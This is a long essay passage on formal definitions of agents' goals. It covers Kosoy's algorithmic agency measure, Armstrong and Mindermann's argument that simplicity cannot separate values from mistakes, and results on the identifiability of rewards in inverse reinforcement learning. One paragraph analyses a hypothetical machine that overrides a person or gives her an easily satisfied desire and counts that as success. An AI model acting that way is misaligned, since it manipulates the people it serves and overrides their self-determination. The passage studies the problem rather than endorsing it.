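Goal-directed intelligence is closely related to Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes optimisation as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states, and treats its formal definition as an open question. Yudkowsky's answer is to measure how small the region is. The observer ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then calculates the share p that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimisation power is log₂(1/p) bits.

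For example, a controller that turns the heating on or off for each of ten hours has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible schedules. If only four of these keep the room at least as comfortable as the controller's own schedule does, p is 1/256 and the controller's optimisation power is 8 bits. Calculating this number requires knowing the controller's goal, and the result depends on how the observer counts the possibilities.

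Kosoy points out that g is essentially optimisation power if U and ζ are fixed, the "outcome" is the policy itself, and each policy has a weight of 2^(−C). In the board game, the policy with the lowest C that wins as often as the machine has a weight of 2^(−400). If the other equally good policies add little to this, a random policy drawn with these weights has about a 2^(−400) chance of doing as well, so the machine has about 400 bits of optimisation power. Subtracting the 100 bits for the goal and the beliefs gives 300 again. Subtracting these bits allows the observer to compare different goals.

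### Without limits on computation

Kosoy first thought that the definition had to include computation, but later found a version that uses only K:

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g,

where ζ₀ is now the ordinary Solomonoff prior. The earlier objection was that "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is a short program. But the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, even though every hypothesis in it is computable. No program can calculate the exact probabilities that the best action depends on, so the short description no longer gives a program for the policy.

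In this version g can be infinite, which means that no computable policy matches or beats the agent's expected utility. Kosoy then calls the agent's policy perfectly goal-directed. Such a policy must be uncomputable, since a computable policy would match itself. It must also be optimal. If a better policy existed, a finite table could list that policy's actions for a long initial period, and the agent could act arbitrarily afterwards. Because of discounting, the distant future hardly matters, so following the table would still beat the original policy, and a finite table is computable.

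Kosoy claims that switching universal machines changes g by at most a constant and does not affect which policies are perfect. Legg–Hutter intelligence lacks this invariance because it applies one prior to every agent, whereas Kosoy's measure uses the prior that makes the most sense of the agent and subtracts a penalty for that prior's complexity.

Some impressive agents score low on the unlimited version. If the board-game machine's beliefs are computable, its score is about 20 bits, because brute-force search is a short program. Agents score high when they have to learn about a world that could be running any program.

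A long planning horizon also matters. A commenter suggested requiring that a program can always tell which of two histories has the higher utility. Kosoy objected that U could then depend on only a finite number of time steps, which rules out even ordinary discounting. With finitely many steps, there are only finitely many situations to plan for, so some finite table is optimal, and its length puts an upper limit on g.

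### The 2023 version

Kosoy returned to the measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, where she calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. She defines

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where M is a universal machine and the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π when the prior is the Solomonoff prior for M. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a limit that the scores may approach without reaching.) The observer now chooses a machine instead of choosing a prior directly. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the goal and the machine. Anyone who wants a dogmatic prior has to pay for a machine with the policy written inside it, which costs about as much as the policy.

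The utility functions are computable functions of infinite histories, which excludes some odd goals. A commenter proposed a function that assigns utility 0 to a history of only zeros but jumps to ¾ if the digit 2 ever appears. Kosoy showed that no program computes it. A program reading zeros must output an estimate after finitely many digits. If it outputs "about 0" after a million digits, the next digit could be a 2, and the estimate would be wrong.

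*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties that Kosoy describes as easy to check:

- AIXI has an infinite score. This needs the proviso that no computable policy matches AIXI, since on some contrived machines AIXI always takes the same action.
- A computable policy's score is at most about K(π). The policy itself is one of those that do as well, so the minimum cannot exceed K(π), and K(U, M) is never negative.
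- There are computable policies with scores as high as one likes, for which g is close to K(π).
- A different reference machine changes g by at most a constant. K(π′) and K(U, M) each change by no more than the length of a compiler, and the comparison of π′ with π does not involve the reference machine.

Because of the limit K(π), Kosoy interprets g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The constant in the last property can be large. With 100-bit compilers between two machines, each of the two terms could change by 100 bits, so a score of 300 on one machine could be anything from 100 to 500 on the other, and a score of 20 would be meaningless.

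Kosoy has not proved that complicated but aimless policies get low scores, but she conjectures that if a program uses coin tosses to generate a policy, the policy's expected g is no higher than about the length of the program. Intelligence would then differ from complexity, since coin tosses easily produce complex strings. If she is right, Shah's agent with its table of random actions would have an enormous K and almost no goal-directed intelligence, as one would want.

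She also considers a version closer to optimisation power:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log(1/Pr) − K(U, M) ],

where Pr is the probability that a policy drawn from a Solomonoff prior over policies does at least as well as π. A third version, g″, replaces the search for the best U and M with an average of 1/Pr over all of them, weighted by simplicity, and takes the logarithm of the result. It therefore does not select a goal for the agent.

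Up to a constant, g′ cannot be higher than g. If the shortest policy that does as well has 400 bits, a random policy has at least about a 2^(−400) chance of doing as well. But the chance could be much higher if many longer policies also succeed. For example, a random-looking string of 1,000 bits needs a program of about 1,000 bits, but a very short program that copies out the next 1,000 coin tosses will almost certainly print such a string. Whether a gap this large can occur for sets of successful policies is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers g, because she can show that some policies have a g close to K(π) but does not know whether the same is true of g′ and g″.

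### Short programs that run for a very long time

A commenter raised a more serious problem, which involves a program that imitates AIXI with a large but finite amount of computation. The program's description consists of the goal, c bits of general instructions, and a number n that determines how long it computes. n can be gigantic and still have a short description, because it can be specified with a fast-growing function such as Ackermann's, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. If n is Ackermann's function of k and k, describing n takes only about log k bits.

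The commenter estimates that such a program's score is at most about 2c + log k, given a plausible but unproved assumption about how well the program compares with similar programs for simpler goals. With c = 200 and k = 1,000, this is about 410 bits. Increasing k to a million adds only 10 bits, although the program computes for unimaginably longer. Some of the strongest optimisers anyone could describe would therefore get modest scores.

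Kosoy replied that she knew about the problem and therefore regards the unlimited version, which has the cleanest theory, as only a toy model. A realistic version would use a cost such as C, under which the logarithm of a gigantic running time is itself gigantic, but the choice of cost is not yet settled. She hopes eventually to base the measure on a "frugal universal prior", a simplicity prior in which every hypothesis has a nearly optimal policy that a computer can feasibly find. Nobody has yet found such a prior.

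### Whether the goal is unique

A high score shows that some goal explains the agent well. To identify what the agent wants, the observer also needs to know that no very different goal explains the agent equally well. Kosoy conjectured early on that intelligent agents have well-defined priors and utility functions. This conjecture opposes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences.

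In her first formal statement, an observer considers a goal and prior (U, ζ) and a rival pair (Ũ, ζ̃). The conjecture says that for any U and ζ of finite cost and any margin ε, there is a threshold g with the following property. If a policy scores at least g under both pairs, then

E_ζ[U | π̃*] ≥ E_ζ[U | π*] − ε,

where π* is an optimal policy for the first pair and π̃* is an optimal policy for the rival. In other words, a machine that adopted the wrong explanation and acted on it perfectly would lose at most ε by the standard of the right one.

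Another commenter objected that this would not reveal U, because two different utility functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that she did not necessarily need to know U, only to produce behaviour that is good according to U. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hoped for a stronger result about an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power, which would let a machine with more power do better by the same standard. She added that her formal statement was probably false, without saying where it fails, but that some alternative might work.

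*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts again with an easier case in which the observer already knows the agent's prior. The score becomes

g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

and the candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions that reach the maximum or come close to it. Kosoy does not expect a stable answer for every object, since there is no canonical way to attribute a utility function to a rock. She expects one for agents with very high scores, and her second conjecture concerns agents that act exactly as AIXI would with some computable utility function.

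Even for such an agent, U cannot be completely unique. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes which gamble an agent prefers, and a few small changes in reward may not affect its choices either. Kosoy therefore calls U₁ and U₂ locally equivalent if, for every infinite history, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

U₁ = αU₂ + β

for all histories that agree with it for long enough. The numbers may differ from one history to another. Her conjecture was that if the same policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, they are locally equivalent.

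Squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1 can change the best policy, because it changes expected values. Kosoy made this point in reply to a commenter who had first suggested that the best policy would stay the same because the best history does. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain utility of 0.6 and an even chance of 1 or 0. It prefers the certain option, since the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. After squaring, the certain option is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

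The same commenter's next suggestion refuted the conjecture. In Go, a strange position that good players never reach could have a utility of −1.01 instead of −1 without changing the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. For any action that the optimal policy avoids, one can set the utility of everything that follows it to 0, and the policy remains optimal. If an agent never presses a certain button, an observer can't tell how bad the agent would find each of the possible results of pressing it.

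She proposed four possible repairs:

- Let U depend only on observations and not on actions.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which depend only on what could happen next from the agent's current situation.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can actually produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that it would never take.

Each repair has a drawback. Comparing only the histories the agent produces may not be enough for a machine meant to pursue the agent's goals better than the agent does, because the machine will produce other histories. Ann and Ben's household had the same problem when a machine offered them plans they had never had before. Kosoy also did not see how to extend the last repair to agents with a finite score.

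A commenter soon found a counterexample to the repair that uses only observations. It amounts to an agent with a green button, a red button and a lamp of each colour. At each step one lamp flashes, and the agent is at least 75% sure that its colour will match the button the agent presses. The two utility functions are 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k), where k is the number of green flashes before the first red one.

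| Green flashes before the first red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Second utility function | 0 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.963 |

Under both functions, the agent should always press green. At the start, pressing green is worth at least 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 by the first function, while pressing red is worth at most 0.25. By the second function, green is worth at least 0.5 and red at most 0.25. Green is better at every later step by the same calculation.

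The functions still represent different preferences, although the agent never has to make a choice that would distinguish them. Suppose it could choose between exactly one green flash for certain and a 60% chance of three, with none otherwise. The first function gives the gamble a higher expected utility (0.525 against 0.5), while the second gives the certain flash a higher one (0.667 against 0.578). Each extra flash adds half as much utility as the one before under the first function and a third as much under the second, so no choice of α and β makes the two match, no matter how late in the run the comparison starts.

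"Always press green" is a very simple policy, so its g₀ is small, whereas Kosoy was interested in agents with an infinite score. The commenter suspected that the problem remains for those agents but found it hard to construct an example. The suspicion seems reasonable, since it would be odd if an agent's attitude to gambles became clear just because the agent also did something very difficult.

Kosoy added a note to the essay saying that the conjecture as stated is false but that other versions might be true. As of August 2026, the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contained no repaired version with a proof. In a later review of the essay, Kosoy wrote that there were still more problems ready to work on than researchers available. It therefore remains unproven that an intelligent agent's goal is unique. Two formal statements of this claim have failed, though neither failure shows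 that every useful version is false.

### Agents worth improving on

Kosoy herself points out a difficulty that would remain even after a proof for perfect agents. She expects an observer to be able to infer a utility function more or less exactly only as g grows without limit. But an agent at that limit already acts optimally, so a machine that learned its goal could not pursue that goal any better. A machine could outperform an agent with a finite score, but its errors about the agent's goal might cancel out the improvement.

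Kosoy's proposed solution is to give the machine an advantage that does not depend on the agent's mistakes. The machine might have more actions or observations than the agent, or faster hardware that can run computations the agent cannot. She prefers faster hardware because she wants the machine to think better, not just have better sensors and tools. She has not yet turned this proposal into a theorem.

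If people are computable, their scores are finite. Kosoy suspects that a finite score leaves a utility function somewhat ambiguous, and that a designer could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps with a method that avoids risks. The second option looks safer, because one wrong value was enough to cause the crash in the railway example.

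## The view that simplicity cannot separate values from mistakes

Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals, in opposition to an earlier result about irrational agents. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour, even if the observer knows everything the person would ever do and always prefers simple explanations.

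The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function behind the actions. Most of these methods assume that people act optimally, apart from random slips at most. But real mistakes follow patterns, because people forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. A machine that takes such a pattern for a preference will help people get something they don't want.

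### Planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so the planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and oversights. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and the environment completely, so they can predict every action and would learn nothing from more observation. They still have to split π into a planner and a reward.

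Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because some planner ignores its input and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no search method works well on every problem without assumptions.

They also use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues about how much a machine can lose through this ignorance. A policy's regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy gets. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose a machine must bring someone tea or coffee, knowing only that one drink is worth 1 and the other −1. If it always brings coffee, its regret could be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever drink is better, and no other method guarantees less.

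### Tea or coffee

A café offers a customer tea or coffee every morning, and she takes coffee nine times in ten. Three explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Chance of coffee | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Takes the drink she wants nine times in ten | 0.9 | Coffee |
| Tea | Takes the drink she wants one time in ten | 0.9 | Tea |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a habit of coffee nine times in ten | 0.9 | Either |

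All three explanations give the same probability to any record of her choices, so even ten years of observations would not favor one over another. For example, the probability that she chooses tea only on the fourth of ten mornings is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%, under each explanation.

The explanations also barely differ in simplicity. The explanation that she wants coffee and the explanation that she wants tea each need the name of a drink and a number for how often she takes it. The habit explanation needs both too, but it doesn't need a step that looks for the preferred option, so it is probably the shortest.

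Her other behavior doesn't settle whether she prefers coffee or tea. Suppose she walks past a tea shop in the rain to reach a coffee bar, and says she loves coffee when a friend asks. A planner that usually works against its reward would also make a tea lover walk past the tea shop and misreport her tastes. The policy already includes what she says, because speaking is one of her actions.

### Why the simplest explanations include useless ones

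Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs for any policy π:

- An indifferent planner that returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything. The customer's habit is an example.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the trivial utility function of π as the reward. On this account the person never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the trivial function. This person always does the worst thing available.

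Let (p, R) be any pair compatible with π, and let (p′, R′) be one of the degenerate pairs. The theorem is that

K(p′, R′) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant that does not depend on the person.

The proof starts with the shortest program that outputs (p, R). An added instruction applies p to R, which produces π. A few more lines turn π into the indifferent planner or the trivial function and add the other half of that degenerate pair. The added code is the same for every pair (p, R), and its length is c. This holds for the simplest compatible pair too, so no explanation of the person's behaviour can be more than c bits shorter than a degenerate one.

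A similar argument works with people's values reversed. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So if (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour, (−p, −R) is too. The tea explanation is the coffee explanation reversed in this way. The lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c, because the program only has to insert two minus signs.

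The constant c depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the intended pair a very short code and all others long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a function, change a sign or search a list for its largest entry. Even in a reasonable language, c might be 10 bits, which is enough for a simplicity prior to favour the sensible pair over its reversal by about a thousand to one. But a different language could remove or reverse those odds, so if a machine relied on them, its conclusions about what people want would depend on its designer's choice of language.

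Counting computation time as well as length does not help much. The indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy planner takes longer if it has to run the policy once for every available action to see which one earns the reward, but if it can read the reward function's code, it can recognise the policy inside and run it just once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because in each degenerate pair one of the two is about as simple as it can be. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex, but a degenerate pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others, in whatever proportion makes the complexities equal.

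### Whether the intended pair is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "intended" if it matches human judgements about what people want and when they are being irrational. They conjecture that the intended pair has a considerably longer description than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair.

Any pair that separates a person's values from their biases has to give the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a person's policy already includes how much they would pay, so these details make the pair more complex than the policy only if the split needs information that the policy lacks.

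Because human judgements about rationality vary so much, Armstrong and Mindermann think a particular split of someone's policy into values and mistakes would contain information about whoever made the split, including their culture and even how they were asked. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of a survey's questions can also change what people say about their own values.

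Disagreement among the judges shows that they use different rules or apply the same rule badly, not that the best rule is long. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account of human rationality without success, but they accept that this is not a proof.

The conjecture bears directly on Kosoy's claim that the extraction rule is short. If a rule E takes a policy and returns the intended pair, then

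K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + K(E) + c.

If the rule is 1,000 bits long, the intended pair is at most about 1,000 bits longer than the shortest possible pair, which is very little compared with a description of everything a person would do. So the conjecture that the intended pair is far from the minimum amounts to saying that no short rule can find it from behaviour. Even if Kosoy is right, a plain simplicity prior could still make the degenerate pairs up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the intended one. If the intended pair were as short as any, its reversal would be about as short too.

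### Two objections about Occam's razor

A critic on LessWrong replied that simplicity might be enough. Each degenerate pair contains the policy π, and the shortest program for π might be the intended planner applied to the intended reward. A search for short programs would then find the intended pair before the degenerate ones built from it.

That would put the intended pair ahead by only the few bits in c, and it would not separate the intended pair from the reversed one. It also assumes that the shortest description of human behaviour uses a planner and a reward. Another participant thought it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that drives what they do. The shortest program might instead grow a brain from a genome and simulate it.

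The critic also argued that the theorem proves too much, because anyone can take a theory in physics and insert two reversals that cancel out. If Occam's razor cannot reject (−p, −R), it should not be able to reject the altered physics either, and would then be useless everywhere. Armstrong answered that the razor plainly works in other fields but this one is different.

A physicist who adopts the altered theory loses nothing, because it makes exactly the same predictions as before. But a machine that adopts (−p, −R) will discard the planner, to avoid the person's mistakes, and then maximise −R itself. The two minus signs cancel only as long as planner and reward stay together. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction. People adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to predict what someone will do, but they attribute preferences in Armstrong's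 sense to satisfy them. An attribution that predicts someone's behaviour well may therefore be a poor guide to satisfying their preferences.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People routinely judge what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People cannot learn them from observation, since all compatible pairs predict the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's principle that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

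Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" starts from the same complete record of a person's policy. He expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and good imitations of experts, so he focuses on what would still be missing, which is a model of the person's mistakes. Training for accuracy can't produce this model, because predictions are equally accurate however one divides a decision into good and bad parts. He thinks the problem would stay very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. Cognitive scientists might solve it one day, but he thinks they are much more likely to find that the question is not well defined.

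Christiano's doubt goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that behaviour does not determine the right pair. He suspects that there may be no right pair. One reader of his essay suggested that, where a preference is unclear, a machine could increase the person's agency instead of guessing. This could be a sensible precaution, but it is also a normative assumption and needs a definition of agency.

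The choice of pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can override a person so that she afterwards maximises whatever reward the machine has selected. One pair compatible with her behaviour describes her as rational throughout, with a reward function that values one thing before the intervention and another after it. Another describes her as wanting the same things as before but being unable to act on them. If the machine uses the first description, it can give her a desire that is very easy to satisfy, and satisfying it will count as a success.

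Knowing the right reward does not remove the problem. Suppose the café's customer wants coffee but mistakenly chooses something else one morning in ten. A machine that took over her choice would get her coffee every morning, so by her own reward function it should take over. The obvious objection is that she would lose her self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann note their model does not yet include.

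### Looking inside the agent

An observer might do better with access to the agent's program. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards would give her opponent Bob a better hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he probably will.

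Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can see which version has the goal of winning money.

This depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. An observer of a human would need further assumptions to work out which patterns of brain activity represent cards, money or Bob. The example shows that two agents with the same behaviour can differ in ways relevant to their goals, but it does not provide a general rule for inferring goals from a mechanism.

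### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy's measure, g, is higher when there is a larger gap between the complexity of matching the agent's success and the complexity of its goal and beliefs, so it does not simply pick out the shortest pair. The degenerate pairs have no such gap. The theorem's extension to computation time does not affect Kosoy's measure either, since the extension concerns a pair's total complexity rather than this gap.

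The measure also rules out the reversed reward for any agent that is good at something difficult. For example, the board-game machine's score for losing was far below its score for winning.

The measure is much less informative about the customer in the café. "Always take coffee" is as short as any description of the goal of getting coffee, so the gap is about 0. "Always take tea" does better at getting tea than she does, and is just as short, so the gap for tea is about 0 too. The measure separates the two goals only if one of them takes work. If she moved to a foreign city where few places sell coffee, and learned the language and the bus routes to find them, no short program could match her success at getting coffee, but a short program that stayed at home would match her success at avoiding it.

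This way of excluding the reversed reward assumes that agents tend to succeed at their goals, which is a normative assumption by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition. One observer might make this assumption, while another attributes to agents the goals they fail at most elaborately. The two could agree on every prediction about the customer, so nothing she does could show which of them is right.

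Kosoy could answer that success is part of what "goal" means, and that a creature which skilfully avoids coffee all its life does not want coffee in any useful sense. That seems right as an account of the word, but it leaves open whether a machine should promote the goals that the definition identifies. A smoker might have tried to quit many times and still be ingenious at finding cigarettes late at night in a strange town. That ingenuity would produce a gap for the goal of getting nicotine. The failed attempts to quit would add little to the gap for quitting, since many simple programs can fail just as well. Most people would still say that the smoker wants to stop. A goal that combined health, comfort and nicotine might explain all the behaviour better, but nobody has calculated such a score for a person.

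Armstrong and Mindermann ask for simple normative assumptions, so calling the presumption normative is not an objection to it. It is short, applies to any agent, and names no human bias. Their theorem is therefore compatible with a weaker form of Kosoy's view, in which people's values cannot be identified by simplicity alone but can be identified by simplicity and one brief assumption about success. Armstrong and Mindermann would still disagree with Kosoy about whether such a brief assumption can reproduce people's judgements of one another's mistakes.

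### What behaviour can identify once the planner is fixed

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually avoid the theorem by choosing a planner in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three common choices. One assumes that people act optimally. Another, maximum causal entropy, assumes that they balance reward against keeping their behaviour as random as possible. The third is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to

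exp(β · Q),

where Q is the expected total reward after the action if they act optimally from then on, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably they choose well.

If the café's customer values coffee d more than tea, the model gives odds of exp(βd) to 1 that she chooses coffee. She chooses it nine times in ten, so βd is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. The observer learns only this product, and so cannot tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully. A β of −2.2 and a d of −1 would fit equally well and would mean she prefers tea, but the model requires β to be positive. That requirement is the normative assumption that lets the observer conclude she prefers coffee.

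An observer who knows β can work out d. A perfect chooser would not reveal d, because she would take coffee every morning whether she preferred it slightly or enormously. Mistakes can therefore be informative to an observer who understands them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites a finding by Chan and colleagues that explicit models of structured irrationality can improve inferences about rewards beyond what perfectly rational behaviour allows.

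When choices have lasting consequences, a further ambiguity appears. Suppose the planner, the discount rate γ and the environment are all known. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, an agent of the partly random kind reveals only how its actions compare in each state, and these changes shift all the actions in a state equally. The converse also holds, so every reward function that produces the same policy has this form. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result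 to very general sets of states and actions, where behaviour also leaves open the rewards for things the agent never does.

As an example of the ambiguity, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 4 inside a coffee bar and 0 everywhere else. The altered reward adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when the customer turns left at a corner that leads to the bar. If she leaves the bar on the next step, she loses 4, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. If she stays forever, she loses 0.4 per step, which also adds up to 3.6 after discounting. Every plan that starts outside the bar has the same total as before, so her behaviour doesn't change.

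Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless under all three common planners as long as the machine uses the inferred reward in the environment it learned from. They cannot guarantee the same in a new environment. If roadworks now sent anyone who turned left back to the corner, the altered reward would still give 3.6 for every left turn, but the customer would never enter the bar and so never lose the 4. A machine that maximised this reward might send her left repeatedly.

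Observing someone in several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

No simple planner describes people exactly, so it matters how much error a nearly correct one can cause in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate began to work out the exact conditions under which each common planner is robust to errors. In a later paper, they extended this work and found that some errors do little harm, but that even a slightly wrong discount rate or model of the effects of actions can make the inferred reward very wrong.

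For example, suppose someone with γ = 0.95 can accept a loss of 1 now to prevent a harm of 100 in 100 steps. She discounts the harm to 100 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6, so she does nothing. An observer who assumes γ = 0.97 calculates that she discounts a harm h to about 0.048h. Since she would not accept a loss of 1 to avoid it, he concludes that h must be less than about 21. His error of 0.02 in γ makes him underestimate how much she minds the harm by a factor of nearly five.

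Some researchers try to make the planner more realistic. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational choices as the best a person can do with an imperfect memory. This is close to Kosoy's model of the patient who chose the wrong pill for lack of time to think. The method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and according to the paper, its memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a broader version of the idea, in which many biases would count as optimal uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult to carry out and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

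Another approach is to add information about rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or people can label it, and training a model to map behaviour directly to rewards. The labels would supply the normative assumptions. The method seems most trustworthy for tasks similar to the labelled ones, and nobody has reliable labels for what a person wants over their whole life.

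Researchers can also model what people believe when they give feedback, since someone who rates an AI system's work may not have seen everything it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how much an observer can learn about the person's real values from the ratings if the observer knows how that person forms beliefs. It calls a model of beliefs "complete" if any difference in values within the model would change at least one rating. With a complete model, the observer can determine the person's values exactly from the ratings, but only if the model is correct.

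Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that even a very simple bias can be impossible to detect from choices. Suppose a man visits two coffee bars, one of which serves good coffee on 80% of visits and the other on 40%. He fails to notice a tenth of the good cups and mistakes a tenth of the bad ones for good, so the bars seem good to him on 74% and 42% of visits. An unbiased man in a town where those are the true figures is exactly as likely to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who sees only the choices therefore cannot do better than random guessing at which man is biased, however many choices he sees.

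Experiments can help detect other biases. A man with confirmation bias discounts bad cups more heavily the more he already trusts a bar. If the observer makes every cup there bad for a while, an unbiased customer will eventually leave and a sufficiently trusting biased one will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of bad cups can make the error rate of this test as low as the observer likes, if the man trusts the bar enough at the start. The test can fail for a fixed bias. For example, a man who misses some good cups but never mistakes a bad one for good reacts to the bad cups just as an unbiased man would. It is still an open problem whether choices alone can reveal confirmation bias.

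This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because a complete policy already includes how a person would respond to every experiment. The bad-coffee test works because the observer already assumes that the man either learns honestly or has one particular bias, and has ruled out planners that prefer bad coffee.

### Predicting behaviour without a unique utility function

A machine that only has to imitate someone may not need to know which compatible reward is the true one, since any compatible pair will do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to settings with several agents. Recovering a player's exact reward can be impossible, so the paper aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses. Even this can be impossible when the data come from a single fixed pair of policies.

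*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in a new situation, given all the models of its goals and beliefs that fit its behaviour so far. It does not try to single out one of these models. If they all imply that the agent will avoid some harmful action in the new situation, it doesn't matter which of them is true.

Economists have faced the same choice for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that in each, multiple reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Inferred reward functions can still be useful. Google Maps fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Google's engineers did not need a deep theory of human error because drivers mostly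 know how to get where they are going.

Inferred preferences can also support predictions about changes with no precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that researchers can learn almost nothing from past sales about the effect of a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish buyers want from a car and used the result to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise more revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and make most Danes better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, sales and emissions figures could test the findings about revenue and emissions. They could not fully test whether most Danes were better off, because a buyer who regularly chose the wrong car would produce the same sales figures as one who wanted it.

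## Defining the goals of agents that are part of the physical world

If someone leaves a mug of hot tea beside the heating controller's thermometer, the thermometer may show "right" while the room is cold. The controller's utility function counts readings, so it scores those hours as highly as hours when the room is at the right temperature. The people who live there care about the room itself, and would mind if the pipes froze even while they were away and observing nothing.

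*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists defining the goals of agents that are part of the physical world as one of the main gaps in AIXI. AIXI's goals depend only on what it observes, whereas people can care about things they never observe. For example, someone can want fewer cases of malaria without ever meeting a patient.

### Caring about what one cannot see

One fix is to have U assign a number to each way the world could be, and to define U′(h) as the expected value of U given the observation history h.

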